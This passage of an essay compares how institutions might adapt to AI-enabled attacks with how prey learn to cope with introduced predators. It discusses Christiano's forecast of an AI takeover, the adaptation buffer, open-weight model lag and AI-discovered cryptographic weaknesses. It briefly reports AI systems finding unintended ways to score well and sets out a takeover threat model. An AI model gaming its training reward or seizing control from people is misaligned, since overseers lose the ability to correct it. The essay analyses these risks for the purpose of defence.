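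Institutions sometimes respond to slow, widely spread harm. Governments phased out the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, although no single disaster had forced them to. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that the chemical industry had not made voters and workers unnecessary. Another objection, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that these scenarios combine gradual disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress came in jolts, people would have events to react to.

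Christiano's version is hard to test because one goal of his imagined system is to look prosperous, so good statistics would fit his account as well as they fit a healthy society. Some tests are possible if one source of information is independent of the organisation whose performance it measures. For example, police records showing a fall in crime while household surveys showed a rise would be the kind of divergence he predicts.

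Kulveit and colleagues note that payments to workers have made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending accounts for around 70%. If AI took over a large part of the work and both shares stayed the same, the economic part of their argument would be much weaker. They also call for research to estimate how far disempowerment has gone, which is a fair reply to the objection that their idea can't be tested. But a falling share alone would not show when disempowerment had become irreversible.

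### Christiano's forecast of a takeover

In November 2026 Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He formerly headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow development, and thinks some of the risk falls within the next six to 12 months.

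A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he gave shorter-term figures in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He said the risk of a takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down.

His main reason at the lectures was that training rewards AI for scoring well, which is different from making it want to help. As models grow more capable, they find ways of scoring well that their trainers never intended, such as the agent with the fake supporter. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer the lectures are named after, added that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. In the interview, Christiano also said that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice things going wrong and respond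 properly. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, according to Constantin.

The evidence about training bears mostly on whether AI systems might try to take control. Whether they would succeed depends on how well institutions respond, and on that he offers an unusually well-informed judgement rather than a measurement. His judgement concerns the extreme case of AI taking control, so banks could become very good at stopping fraud in the same three years without making his forecast any less likely.

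### Observations that would weaken the case

The argument from speed would be much weaker if under-resourced institutions began to speed up their defenses at the pace of AI's progress. A town council that now takes a year to install an important fix would have to cut that to about a month within a year to match METR's current trend. The argument would also be weaker if the number of undefended tactics stayed level while AI time horizons doubled several more times.

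Investigators could weaken the argument from unrecognisable methods by repeatedly working out new AI-devised tactics within days, especially if the AI was already much better than human experts in that field. Successes against manipulation would be more informative than successes against software attacks, because surprises seem most likely in psychology.

If society went through a series of serious but recoverable failures, and the reforms after each one prevented another of its kind, that would be good evidence that society gets medium-sized warnings and uses them. For gradual harm, the equivalent evidence would be a government restricting a profitable use of AI because some independent measure was slowly declining, before any scandal forced it to act.

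Christiano's forecast has a deadline, so time will provide some evidence about it. If development continues at full speed for three years without a takeover, someone who began evenly split between his 50% estimate and a rival estimate of 1% should lower their confidence in his from a half to about a third. If governments slow development, as he hopes, three years without a takeover would be much weaker evidence against his estimate.

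## The case that defenders need time bought for them

Optimists and pessimists mostly argue about how fast institutions learn once a tactic is in use. A third view is that institutions can learn fast enough if they start before the attackers do, but probably not otherwise. Its proponents look for ways to give defenders advance notice.

Notice fits easily into the queue model. Suppose a defence takes D months to devise and spread, and defenders hear of a tactic B months before anyone uses it. The time to defence counts from first use, so it shrinks to

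W = D − B

or to zero if B is larger than D. With four months' notice, a defence that takes 18 months leaves its targets exposed for 14. If four new tactics appear each year, the number open at once falls from six to about 4.7. But a software fix that takes three months to write and install would be ready before the first attack. Short buffers therefore help most where defenders are already quick.

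### Preparing at more than one point

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through five steps. Someone develops a capability, it becomes available to others, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most proposals for governing advanced AI act on the first two steps, by limiting what companies build or release. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Bernardi and colleagues expect this to become harder as training gets cheaper, so they want more adaptation, their term for work on the last three steps. They compare it with climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

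Adaptation can mean avoiding a dangerous use of AI, defending against it, or remedying the damage. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to particular people, to steal secrets from an arms manufacturer. The company can make the attack harder to launch by hiding its employees' names and contact details, and the state can deter it with a credible threat of punishment. If the emails arrive anyway, training and warning software make them less likely to succeed. The company can also restrict its most sensitive files to a few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them.

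The criminal may still get the plans and sell them to a foreign state. Planting false documents among the real ones would make the stolen plans less useful. The government can also give engineers reasons not to work for that state, since building a weapon often takes know-how that nobody has written down.

Training and filters depend on recognising something suspicious, but the approval rule, the false documents and least privilege would work even against an email unlike any seen before. Bernardi and colleagues offer the measures as illustrations and do not say how effective each would be.

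To choose among measures, they propose a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify the risks that AI creates or worsens, forecast them and assess how serious they are.
2. Find possible responses and compare them.
3. Put the best ones in place, measure whether they work, and begin again.

For the arms manufacturer, the cycle might start when a developer's tests show that an unreleased model writes unusually convincing phishing emails. The manufacturer could then compare more training with a stricter approval rule, adopt one, and send its own staff fake emails to see how many get through. The first two steps can be finished before any criminal has the model, but only if the developer shares its results. When Bernardi and colleagues wrote, the UK's AI Safety Institute was not getting pre-release access to leading models.

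They also recommend staged release, in which a company gradually makes a model available to more people, much as conservationists sometimes expose naive animals to predators under controlled conditions. But learning about a danger early doesn't guarantee that institutions will act early. As they point out, governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

### The adaptation buffer

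In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, named this period of notice the adaptation buffer. During it, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, but most attackers can't do it yet. Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals by tracking advanced chips, guarding the files that make up a trained model, and building in safeguards.

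Toner thinks such a policy can work for the most advanced models at any given time, but not for a fixed level of ability. Training the best model in the world takes an enormous computing cluster, so a government can find out who is doing it. But once someone has built a model that can help a novice hack a power grid, building another with the same ability gets cheaper every year. To stop that ability from spreading, the government would have to watch more and more people. She asks readers to imagine nuclear weapons that needed less and less uranium, until governments had to scrutinize anyone with a large plot of land because of the traces in the soil.

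Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, note that even for nuclear weapons, which depend on a scarce material, nonproliferation has required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation.

In a buffer strategy, defenders accept that the capability will spread and use the delay to prepare. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the delay: developers can keep new models private for a while so that attackers get them later, and better forecasts can let defenders start sooner. She judged that by 2025 tests had already shown clearly enough that AI would help novices make known pathogens, so preparations should have begun. For cyberattacks, she suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building the newest AI skills into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover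 from a major attack.

Toner acknowledges limits to the strategy. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She also excludes AI takeover from her argument, because people have long experience with the misuse of new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Her proposal therefore addresses the pessimists' concerns about crime and terrorism, but hardly addresses Christiano's.

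### How long a buffer lasts

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost fell fastest just after a model first reached the score, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold a year.

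If an attack first costs C in computing and criminals are willing to pay c, the number of years until they can afford it is roughly

t = ln(C/c) / ln 13

Suppose an attack costs $1 million when a laboratory first shows that it is possible, and criminals will pay $10,000. The price has to fall 100-fold, which takes about 1.8 years at the average rate or about 13 months at the faster early rate. An attack that starts at $20,000 becomes affordable in just over three months at the average rate. The Firefox attack that Ament and colleagues built with GLM 5.3 cost about $1,000, so its price would have given defenders no extra time.

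Attackers also need a model that will carry out their requests. A company can refuse requests and close accounts when it runs the model on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a more direct estimate of the buffer. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before each major open-weight model's release a closed model with an equal or higher score first became publicly available. Several flagship open-weight models were two to six months behind.

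The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its files became public on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days simply because time had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give somewhat longer buffers. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. One plausible reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind, according to Epoch AI's review of its 2025 findings.

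A buffer of two to ten months is thus a reasonable guess for general ability, though overall scores can overstate or understate a model's hacking ability. The buffer is longer if counted from when a laboratory first tests a private model, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores privately before any public release. But that extra time helps the rest of society only if the company tells somebody, and it ends at once if a thief copies the model.

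### Three uses of a buffer in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, which shows how much a well-staffed team can do with early access to such a model.

Raschka's dates give a rough idea of how long the advantage lasted. The public could use another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, by June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could download, scored higher than Fable 5 when it came out in November. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, the chosen defenders had about two months before outsiders could use a similar model, and at most seven before anyone could download one. The programme's value also depends on how quickly organisations installed the fixes, because GLM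 5.3 could turn published fixes into attacks by late October.

Anthropic's other two uses of a buffer concerned cryptography. On November 16 it showed several outside experts a set of results on lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in the geometry of grids with hundreds of dimensions. It published the results on November 30, and the experts released their verdict the same day in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group [CIRG], 2026).

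The main result was a new way for a quantum computer to attack certain structured lattices. These are the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards for agreeing on secret keys and signing data. A structured lattice consists of k components, each of size n. With k fixed, the attack's running time grows roughly as n^(log n). This growth is called quasi-polynomial and is far slower than exponential. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 increases a running time of n^(log₂ n) from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while a running time of 2ⁿ increases from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

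Those constants make the attack useless at present. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need vastly fewer, and even those are far beyond practical reach. Stronger versions of the standards also increase k while keeping n at 256, so the slow growth in n does not directly apply to them. But CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, and nobody yet knows whether they will make the standards easier to break.

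NIST (2026), the US agency responsible for the standards, announced on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum cryptography. The notice let experts give the public a considered answer on the day of publication. Since the attack was impractical, this was a fairly easy test of the process. CIRG advises combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems so that operators can replace a broken scheme quickly. This advice is useful whatever the next attack is.

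The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 are more serious, because they affect cryptography already in use. The companies had privately warned the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some current systems, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). The National Security Agency told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum standards and to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that protect ordinary websites.

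In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and even the exact dates of discovery. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027. The outcome is still unknown. If no attacker rediscovers the weaknesses before most organisations have switched, this will be the best example so far of a buffer giving defenders enough time.

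The lattice results show one risk of this plan, because they concern the same family of standards that the agencies want everyone to adopt. If the lattice attack had been practical, an AI system would have undermined the replacement just as others were exposing the original.

A public warning also makes a secret harder to keep. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how experts immediately began guessing what had been discovered. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out that the discovery might be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. These curves are a common basis for web encryption. Whether or not he is right, hostile governments can read the same guidance. Defenders need to know which algorithm is weak to replace it, but attackers who learn this will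 know where to search.

### A waiting period between models

So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves how much notice to give. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require some notice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that leading laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, but his plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training.

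This rule applies to frontier models, so it avoids Toner's main objection to nonproliferation. A government would have to watch a few companies with huge computing clusters, which is much easier than watching everyone with a good graphics card. The wait would also apply while a model was used only inside the company. Lawfare criticises rules that focus on public release for missing that stage, when some of the most serious future risks might arise.

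But the time gained is modest. Each wait would be shorter than the time METR estimates AI time horizons take to double. It would also delay the arrival of new capabilities more than the spread of existing ones. If open-weight developers kept working while the leaders waited 90 days, they could close almost all of a 93-day gap. They probably depend on the leaders for some of their progress, though, so the gap might shrink less.

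David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new competitor might struggle to pay for. Lawfare warns that if the standards for licensing model releases are vague, approval may depend on good relations with the government. It adds that licensing could hurt American companies competing with China.

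The objection points to a real incentive, but a waiting period for the strongest models could still reduce risk, and it would slow Anthropic too. Lawmakers could limit the risk of regulatory capture by applying the rules only above a high level of capability, publishing the criteria, and leaving the tests to people the laboratories don't pay. If Anthropic resisted those terms, Sacks's explanation would look much more convincing.

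### How a buffer can fail

Defenders may waste the time bought for them. Cryptographers had warned about quantum computers for decades before NIST completed its first post-quantum standards in August 2024. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI were in no hurry to switch until the recent discoveries. Waiting was reasonable if large quantum computers were still far off, but it shows that defenders can make little use of early warning about a distant threat.

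Some cases are more encouraging. Bernardi and colleagues mention two US research agencies that funded work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding flaws. The agencies may have been able to act early because they had money and staff set aside for a problem that had not yet hurt anyone, while a small hospital has to take the money from something else.

Defenders who start an upgrade late may have to rush it. Soghoian fears something like the Y2K upgrade, the worldwide effort to stop computers failing at the start of the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. For a hospital, losing its records to a botched upgrade is almost as bad as losing them to an attacker. An upgrade also can't protect encrypted messages that an attacker has already copied, because the attacker can decrypt them whenever a method becomes available.

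Early access to information about weaknesses rarely goes to the people who need the most help. Soghoian understands that the experts who know about the new weaknesses have had to promise secrecy and risk losing access to information if they speak. NIST's statement names no affected algorithm. Yet internet encryption depends partly on volunteers and underfunded laboratories, who would have to write and check much of the replacement software. If they learn the details last, they will be late to start work that everyone else is waiting for.

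Government control could further limit who knows the methods. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of December 6 that the NSA had already halted the companies' AI research on cryptography and had proposed that any future work require security clearances and give the agency a "first look" at the findings. That might keep methods from criminals. But the NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it has a reason to leave some weaknesses unfixed. Clearances would probably also exclude most foreign cryptographers, whose countries use the same algorithms.

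A rival can end the buffer by finding such weaknesses itself, without stealing anything. Anthropic and OpenAI found theirs separately, both within recent months, which suggests that any laboratory at about their level could now make such discoveries. The companies warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". Their own switch may take almost seven months from the announcement, longer than the usual lag of open-weight models by Raschka's measure. They may have more time than this comparison implies, because their unreleased models are presumably ahead of any he could count and a rival would still have to look in the right place. Most other organisations will need longer than the companies to switch.

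All three uses of a buffer in 2026 concerned software or mathematics, where an expert who sees an attack can usually identify the flaw. Nobody has yet shown that a developer could better protect people by finding a new manipulation method in an unreleased model and warning the public. The warning might even spread the method to more con artists than it stopped.

### Where the three views part

The three views make different assumptions about four things:

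1. **How long a working defence takes.** Optimists have in mind a browser maker that can fix a flaw within weeks, and pessimists a council that takes more than a year to change its procedures. A buffer of a few months is enough for the browser maker but not for the council.
2. **How many tactics arrive at once.** Preparing for one threat at a time may be manageable. In late 2026, cryptographers had to deal with the withheld weaknesses and Anthropic's lattice attack, while CIRG noted separate new attacks on structured lattices that built on an OpenAI result.
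3. **Whether defences generalise.** If existing precautions stop most new tactics, as optimists expect, institutions can manage with little warning. Otherwise somebody has to discover each tactic early and describe it to the people at risk.
4. **How new AI's tactics are.** Optimists expect mostly familiar methods, and the darkest forecasts involve methods that nobody could recognise even when watching them. Buying time helps most in between, with tactics such as the cryptographic attacks, which are new but still intelligible to experts.

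## How fast prey learn to respond to a new predator

Prey vary widely in how quickly they develop a defence against a new predator. Impala and wildebeest became more vigilant within three months of the return of large cats (West, Letnic and colleagues, 2017, *Predator exposure improves anti-predator responses in a threatened mammal*). But three species of potoroo, a small relative of the kangaroo, died out about ten years after red foxes settled in parts of New South Wales (Wooster, Ramp and colleagues, 2024, *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness*).

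The impala and wildebeest were recovering a defence their ancestors had needed, whereas foxes were new to the potoroos. Biologists still disagree about how long prey take to adjust to a predator their ancestors never faced, and the answer depends partly on what counts as adjusting.

### Four kinds of naiveté

Wooster and colleagues describe four forms of prey naiveté. Prey may not recognise the predator as a threat. Charles Darwin wrote of "very silly birds" on an island that had never had people, where hunters could walk up to them (Wallach, Ramp and colleagues, 2022, *Savviness of prey to introduced predators*). Prey may also recognise the danger but respond in the wrong way, such as by freezing when the predator hunts by scent. They may respond sensibly and still be outmatched, for example if they run from a predator built for long chases. Or they may overreact and spend so much time on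 guard that they go hungry.

Most experiments are better at detecting whether prey recognise a predator than whether their response works. Wooster and colleagues mixed 30 peanut fragments into trays of sand and put either fox droppings or the dung of a local herbivore beside them. They ran the experiment in the deserts of Australia, where foxes had arrived about a century earlier, and in Israel and California, where small mammals evolved alongside foxes. Animals in all three places became more vigilant near the fox droppings. The Australian animals also reduced their time at the trays more than the others did, but ate as many peanut fragments as before. The experiment could not show whether more vigilant animals are more likely to escape a fox.

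Prey can recognise a predator and still take risks around it. In *Australian native mammals recognize and respond to alien predators*, Banks, Carthey and Bytheway (2018) combined 94 measured responses to signs of predators. The mammals consistently recognised foxes, perhaps because their ancestors had lived for thousands of years with the dingo, another member of the dog family. They also responded to feral cats, but in four of the seven cat studies they took risks instead of avoiding the cats. Banks and colleagues conclude that a simple failure to recognise cats and foxes can't explain why these predators do so much damage in Australia.

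### How a defence develops

An animal can learn from its own narrow escapes, learn from other animals, or inherit traits that helped its parents survive. Narrow escapes are fairly common because even good hunters often miss. West and colleagues cite a failure rate of up to 71% for lions. Learning from others is even faster in groups, where one animal's escape can teach many. Natural selection is slower because it requires deaths and its effects appear only in the next generation.

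The best-documented case is the burrowing bettong, a marsupial of about 1.5 kilograms that lives in shared warrens. Foxes and cats helped wipe it out on the Australian mainland, but it survived on islands where it had met almost no predatory mammals for over 7,000 years. In October 2014, West and colleagues moved 352 bettongs into a fenced area of 26 square kilometres in South Australia that contained feral cats, and a smaller group into an area without cats for comparison.

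Some radio-collared bettongs lived with cats and others did not. At night, a researcher walked towards each bettong at half a metre per second and measured the distance between them when it fled. After six months, this flight distance had changed by about the same amount in both groups. At both 12 and 18 months, it had grown by about 18 metres more in the bettongs living with cats than in the others. Because the same individuals had changed, West and colleagues attribute the difference to learning rather than selection.

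Bettongs may learn faster than these dates suggest. The area held only one cat for the first eight months, and the researchers added five more between June and August 2015, so most bettongs had had little chance to meet a cat by the six-month test. The samples were also small, with seven animals in each group at 18 months. The bettongs living with cats did not become significantly more vigilant while they fed.

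The bettongs living with cats then developed larger hind feet and heads than the others, according to a five-year study of the population by Moseby, Van der Weyde and colleagues (2023), *Addressing prey naivety in native mammals by accelerating selection for antipredator traits*. When the researchers moved animals from both groups to a shared environment, the descendants of the cat-exposed group still had larger feet, which suggests that they inherited the trait. Wallach and colleagues report that the increase in size and speed happened within four years.

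Cats may not explain all of the difference, because the bettongs without cats were more crowded and a shortage of food can favour smaller bodies. But a separate experiment supports the idea that the cats made the bettongs better at fleeing. In *Predator exposure enhances the escape behaviour of a small marsupial*, Tay, Fleming and colleagues (2021) released bettongs into a runway and startled them. Those from the area with cats reacted more readily and ran faster, although their paths were no harder to predict.

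Moose can relearn an old defence in less than one generation. Wallach and colleagues report that where wolves and brown bears had been absent for decades, moose responded less to the predators' sounds and scents and were easier to kill when the predators first returned. Joel Berger and two colleagues reported in 2001 that moose mothers near Yellowstone became much more sensitive to wolf howls after losing calves to wolves. Moose might not learn as quickly about a predator their species had never met.

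### Do prey need 200 generations?

The slowest well-known estimate is that prey might need around 200 generations, on average, before they show defensive behaviour towards a new predator. That is about 200 years for a species with one generation a year. The estimate comes from *Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators* (Anton, Geraldi and colleagues, 2020), which combined 40 studies covering 47 sites around the world. Prey in the sea and in fresh water were naive towards introduced predators, but land animals on average were not. Naiveté was strongest where the predator had no native relative in the same genus, and it faded over time.

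Wallach and colleagues found no such trend. They combined 26 studies, containing 134 experiments on 36 species of small mammal, and compared reactions to the scent of native and introduced predators. They measured wariness as

g = (M₁ − M₂) / S

Here M₁ is the average response to the predator's scent, M₂ is the average response to a control scent, and S is the ordinary variation among the animals tested. By convention, a g of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. For both native and introduced predators, g was 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 0.9. Wariness was unrelated to how long the prey had lived with an introduced predator, although every such pair had shared a site for less than 200 years.

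These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Wallach and colleagues studied only land mammals, and Anton and colleagues also found no general naiveté among land prey.

The lack of a clear trend also doesn't rule out slow improvement. Wallach and colleagues' best estimate was that g rises by 0.003 per generation, with a confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.014. Over 200 generations, the best estimate would add 0.6, as much as the entire average response, and the interval would allow anything from a fall of 1.6 to a rise of 2.8. The finding that prey were about equally wary of native and introduced predators is more informative.

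The choice of studies probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Wallach and colleagues excluded laboratory and enclosure experiments, and any on captive-born or relocated animals. They kept only free-living animals from places where the predator was already present, nearly all of them born there. This was reasonable, because they wanted to know whether naiveté persists in experienced prey, and earlier reviews had mixed experienced with inexperienced animals. But as a result, every population in their data had survived its first contact with the predator.

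Suppose ten species meet a new predator. Four become wary within five years and survive. The other six never do, and die out within 20 years. A biologist who arrives after 50 years will find only the four wary species, and so will one who arrives after 150. Both will conclude that prey learn quickly and that the time since the predator arrived makes no difference. Their conclusion is an example of survivorship bias, since it holds for the four survivors but not for the six species that died out.

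*Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* (Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic, 2015) describes prey naiveté as a serious concern in Australia, where introduced predators have caused declines and extinctions among more than 20 species of small mammal. Wallach and colleagues accept that naiveté may have contributed to past extinctions, though nobody can now test this. They also note that most field studies concern species that are not threatened. The estimate of 200 generations has the same bias, because Anton and colleagues could include only prey that survived long enough to be studied.

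Prey can also survive alongside a new predator without becoming wary of it. Bandicoots in Tasmania still don't avoid dogs and cats after about 200 years with them, according to *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* Perhaps pets there kill too few bandicoots for avoiding them to be worth the effort. On the mainland, where dingoes have lived for thousands of years, bandicoots do avoid dogs.

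The evidence suggests that many land mammals learn to recognise a new predator within years rather than centuries, if they survive long enough. There is much less evidence on how many species do survive that long, and prey in water seem to do worse.

### When adaptation is too slow

Golden eagles colonised the islands off California where the island fox lives. The foxes soon changed the hours at which they were active, but the eagles still killed them faster than they could breed, as *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control* recounts. The foxes recovered only after conservationists relocated the eagles and bred foxes in captivity.

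Birds on Guam did even worse against the brown tree snake, which reached the island shortly after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. Within about four decades, it had eliminated most of the native forest birds. The snake climbs trees at night and eats eggs, chicks and roosting adults. Birds killed in their first encounter with it had no chance to learn to avoid it.

Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a population adapts in time to stop its own decline. Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt worked out the mathematics in 1995. In their model, a sudden change in the environment makes deaths exceed births. The population shrinks, but natural selection makes each generation better suited to the new conditions. If selection works fast enough, the decline slows and then reverses, so a graph of population size looks like a U. But the population may first fall so low that one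 bad season kills the last few animals.

A simplified version shows how tight the deadline can be. If a population starts with N₀ animals and loses a share d in each generation, the number left after t generations is

N = N₀ × (1 − d)^t

It falls below a critical size C once t exceeds

ln(N₀/C) / −ln(1 − d)

If a population of 10,000 animals shrinks by 20% each generation, it falls below 100 in the 21st generation (ln(100) / −ln(0.8) ≈ 20.6). If fewer than 100 animals are too few to recover, a defence that takes 200 generations to develop would come far too late.

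| Starting population | Lost per generation | First generation with fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 42 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 44 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 228 |

Starting with 100 times as many animals only doubles the time available, while halving the rate of loss slightly more than doubles it. To survive 200 generations, a population of 10,000 could lose no more than about 2.3% per generation.

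The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the defence does nothing until it is complete. If the loss instead fell steadily from 20% to zero as the prey adapted, the population could take a little over 40 generations to adapt fully and still have 100 animals left. Partial defences therefore help a great deal, but the prey would still have to adapt about five times as fast as the average Anton and colleagues estimated.

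### Practising on real predators

Conservationists often protect threatened animals by fencing predators out. Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic argue that this makes the animals more naive about predators. Watching for predators takes time away from feeding, so where there are no predators, less watchful animals do better and the habit disappears.

Animals can lose their defences against predators quickly. After 13 years on an island without dingoes or cats, northern quolls (small marsupial predators) responded less to the scent of both than mainland quolls did, Wallach and colleagues report. Brushtail possums that had spent 15 years without introduced predators stayed on the ground for longer than possums that lived with such predators. Predators tend to be scarcer around people, and animals in close contact with people reduce their defences within 20 generations on average. Anton and colleagues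 estimate that building a defence against a new predator takes ten times as long, although the two figures come from different species and methods.

Trainers have tried to teach captive animals about predators with water pistols, rubber bands and stuffed animals on wheels. The animals sometimes changed their behaviour, but few studies showed that they lived longer after release. Moseby and colleagues knew of no case where such training had improved survival against an introduced predator. One of the successes used live predators to train a bird called the houbara bustard.

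They therefore proposed controlled exposure. Managers would put a few sterilised, radio-collared predators among a healthy population of wild prey, and keep another population elsewhere as insurance. Some prey would die, some would learn from narrow escapes or from one another, and those with useful traits would leave more offspring. If too many prey died, the managers would remove the predators. Over time, they would gradually add more predators until the prey could cope with the numbers found outside the fence.

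It is hard to choose how many deaths to allow, because heavier losses strengthen selection but also bring the population closer to a size from which it can't recover. Moseby and colleagues also warn that developing a defence against an introduced predator is likely to be much harder than regaining one against a native predator.

Earlier experience with cats has had mixed effects on the survival of animals released among them. Bilbies, which are long-eared burrowing marsupials, were more likely to survive their first 40 days after release if they had already lived with cats, according to UNSW's *Predator exposure can help vulnerable species survive in the wild* (2019). Bettongs gained no clear advantage in the two releases described in *Individual traits influence survival of a reintroduced marsupial* (Bannister, Letnic and colleagues, 2021). In each, researchers moved bettongs that had spent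 at least three years with cats, and others that had never met one, into a new area where cats lived.

| Release | Cats per square km | Survivors used to cats | Survivors new to cats | Tracking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.41 | 3 of 19 | 1 of 20 | about 100 days |
| 2018 | 0.11 | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 | about 250 days |

When Bannister and colleagues pooled the releases, a bettong's chance of surviving 100 days was 58% if it was used to cats and 55% if it was not. The number of cats seemed to matter far more. In 2017, only 10% of all the bettongs survived 100 days. Before the 2018 release, the researchers cut the number of cats to about a quarter, and 96% of the bettongs survived 100 days. The years also differed in other ways, such as the number of rabbits, so cat numbers may not account for the whole improvement.

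The bettongs from the cat area were warier, faster and larger, but they still died at about the same rate as the others. Bannister and colleagues suggest that three years had not changed them enough, or that cats outmatch them. Large feet helped bettongs survive in 2018, when there were few cats, but not in 2017. A modest improvement in defence may therefore help only when attacks are fairly rare. Katherine Moseby told UNSW that native species may need "decades or even centuries" to develop the skills to combat cats and foxes.

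### Which defences work on strangers

Old defences seem to work better against an unfamiliar predator when it closely resembles a known one. Biologists call this the predator archetype hypothesis. Prey may react to features that a group of predators share, such as shape, smell or hunting style. Moseby and colleagues cite experiments in which fish that had learned to recognise one predator also reacted to its close relatives, but less to distant ones. Anton and colleagues' finding about native relatives is consistent with this, as is the possibility that dingoes prepared Australian mammals for foxes.

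The prey must be able to detect the resemblance. Evidence on this from skinks, a kind of lizard, conflicts. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* describes skinks that avoided black rats on an island where Pacific rats had lived for about 3,000 years, and reports the suggestion that the Pacific rats had prepared them. But *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* mentions Pacific island skinks that reacted to the smell of Pacific rats but not to that of ship rats, which are the same species as black rats.

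Regular contact with some predators may also help prey keep their defences against others, including predators that have disappeared. According to the multipredator hypothesis, this happens because defences against different predators evolve as a package. An animal that still has to watch for eagles may therefore stay alert to cats. This would explain why complete isolation from predators does so much harm, and why Moseby and colleagues think a little predation could keep prey prepared for more than one kind of predator.

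Freshwater animals might also do badly against new predators because they have less experience with newcomers. Land animals have met many waves of newcomers as species spread between continents, while lakes and rivers are more isolated. *Using effect size benchmarks* attributes this argument to the ecologists Cox and Lima, who expected sea creatures to cope about as well as land animals. Anton and colleagues found naiveté about new predators in the sea as well, so isolation can't be the whole explanation.

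Carthey and Blumstein (2018) combined eight explanations of this kind into one framework. It uses the prey's past experience to predict, in 11 situations, whether they can tell a predator's signs from harmless ones and whether they are likely to survive. These situations might include the return of a predator that prey have forgotten or the arrival of one unlike any they have known. Carthey and Banks had earlier suggested that how narrowly prey define danger also matters. An animal that flees only from one particular smell is easier to surprise than one that flees from anything large that approaches quickly.

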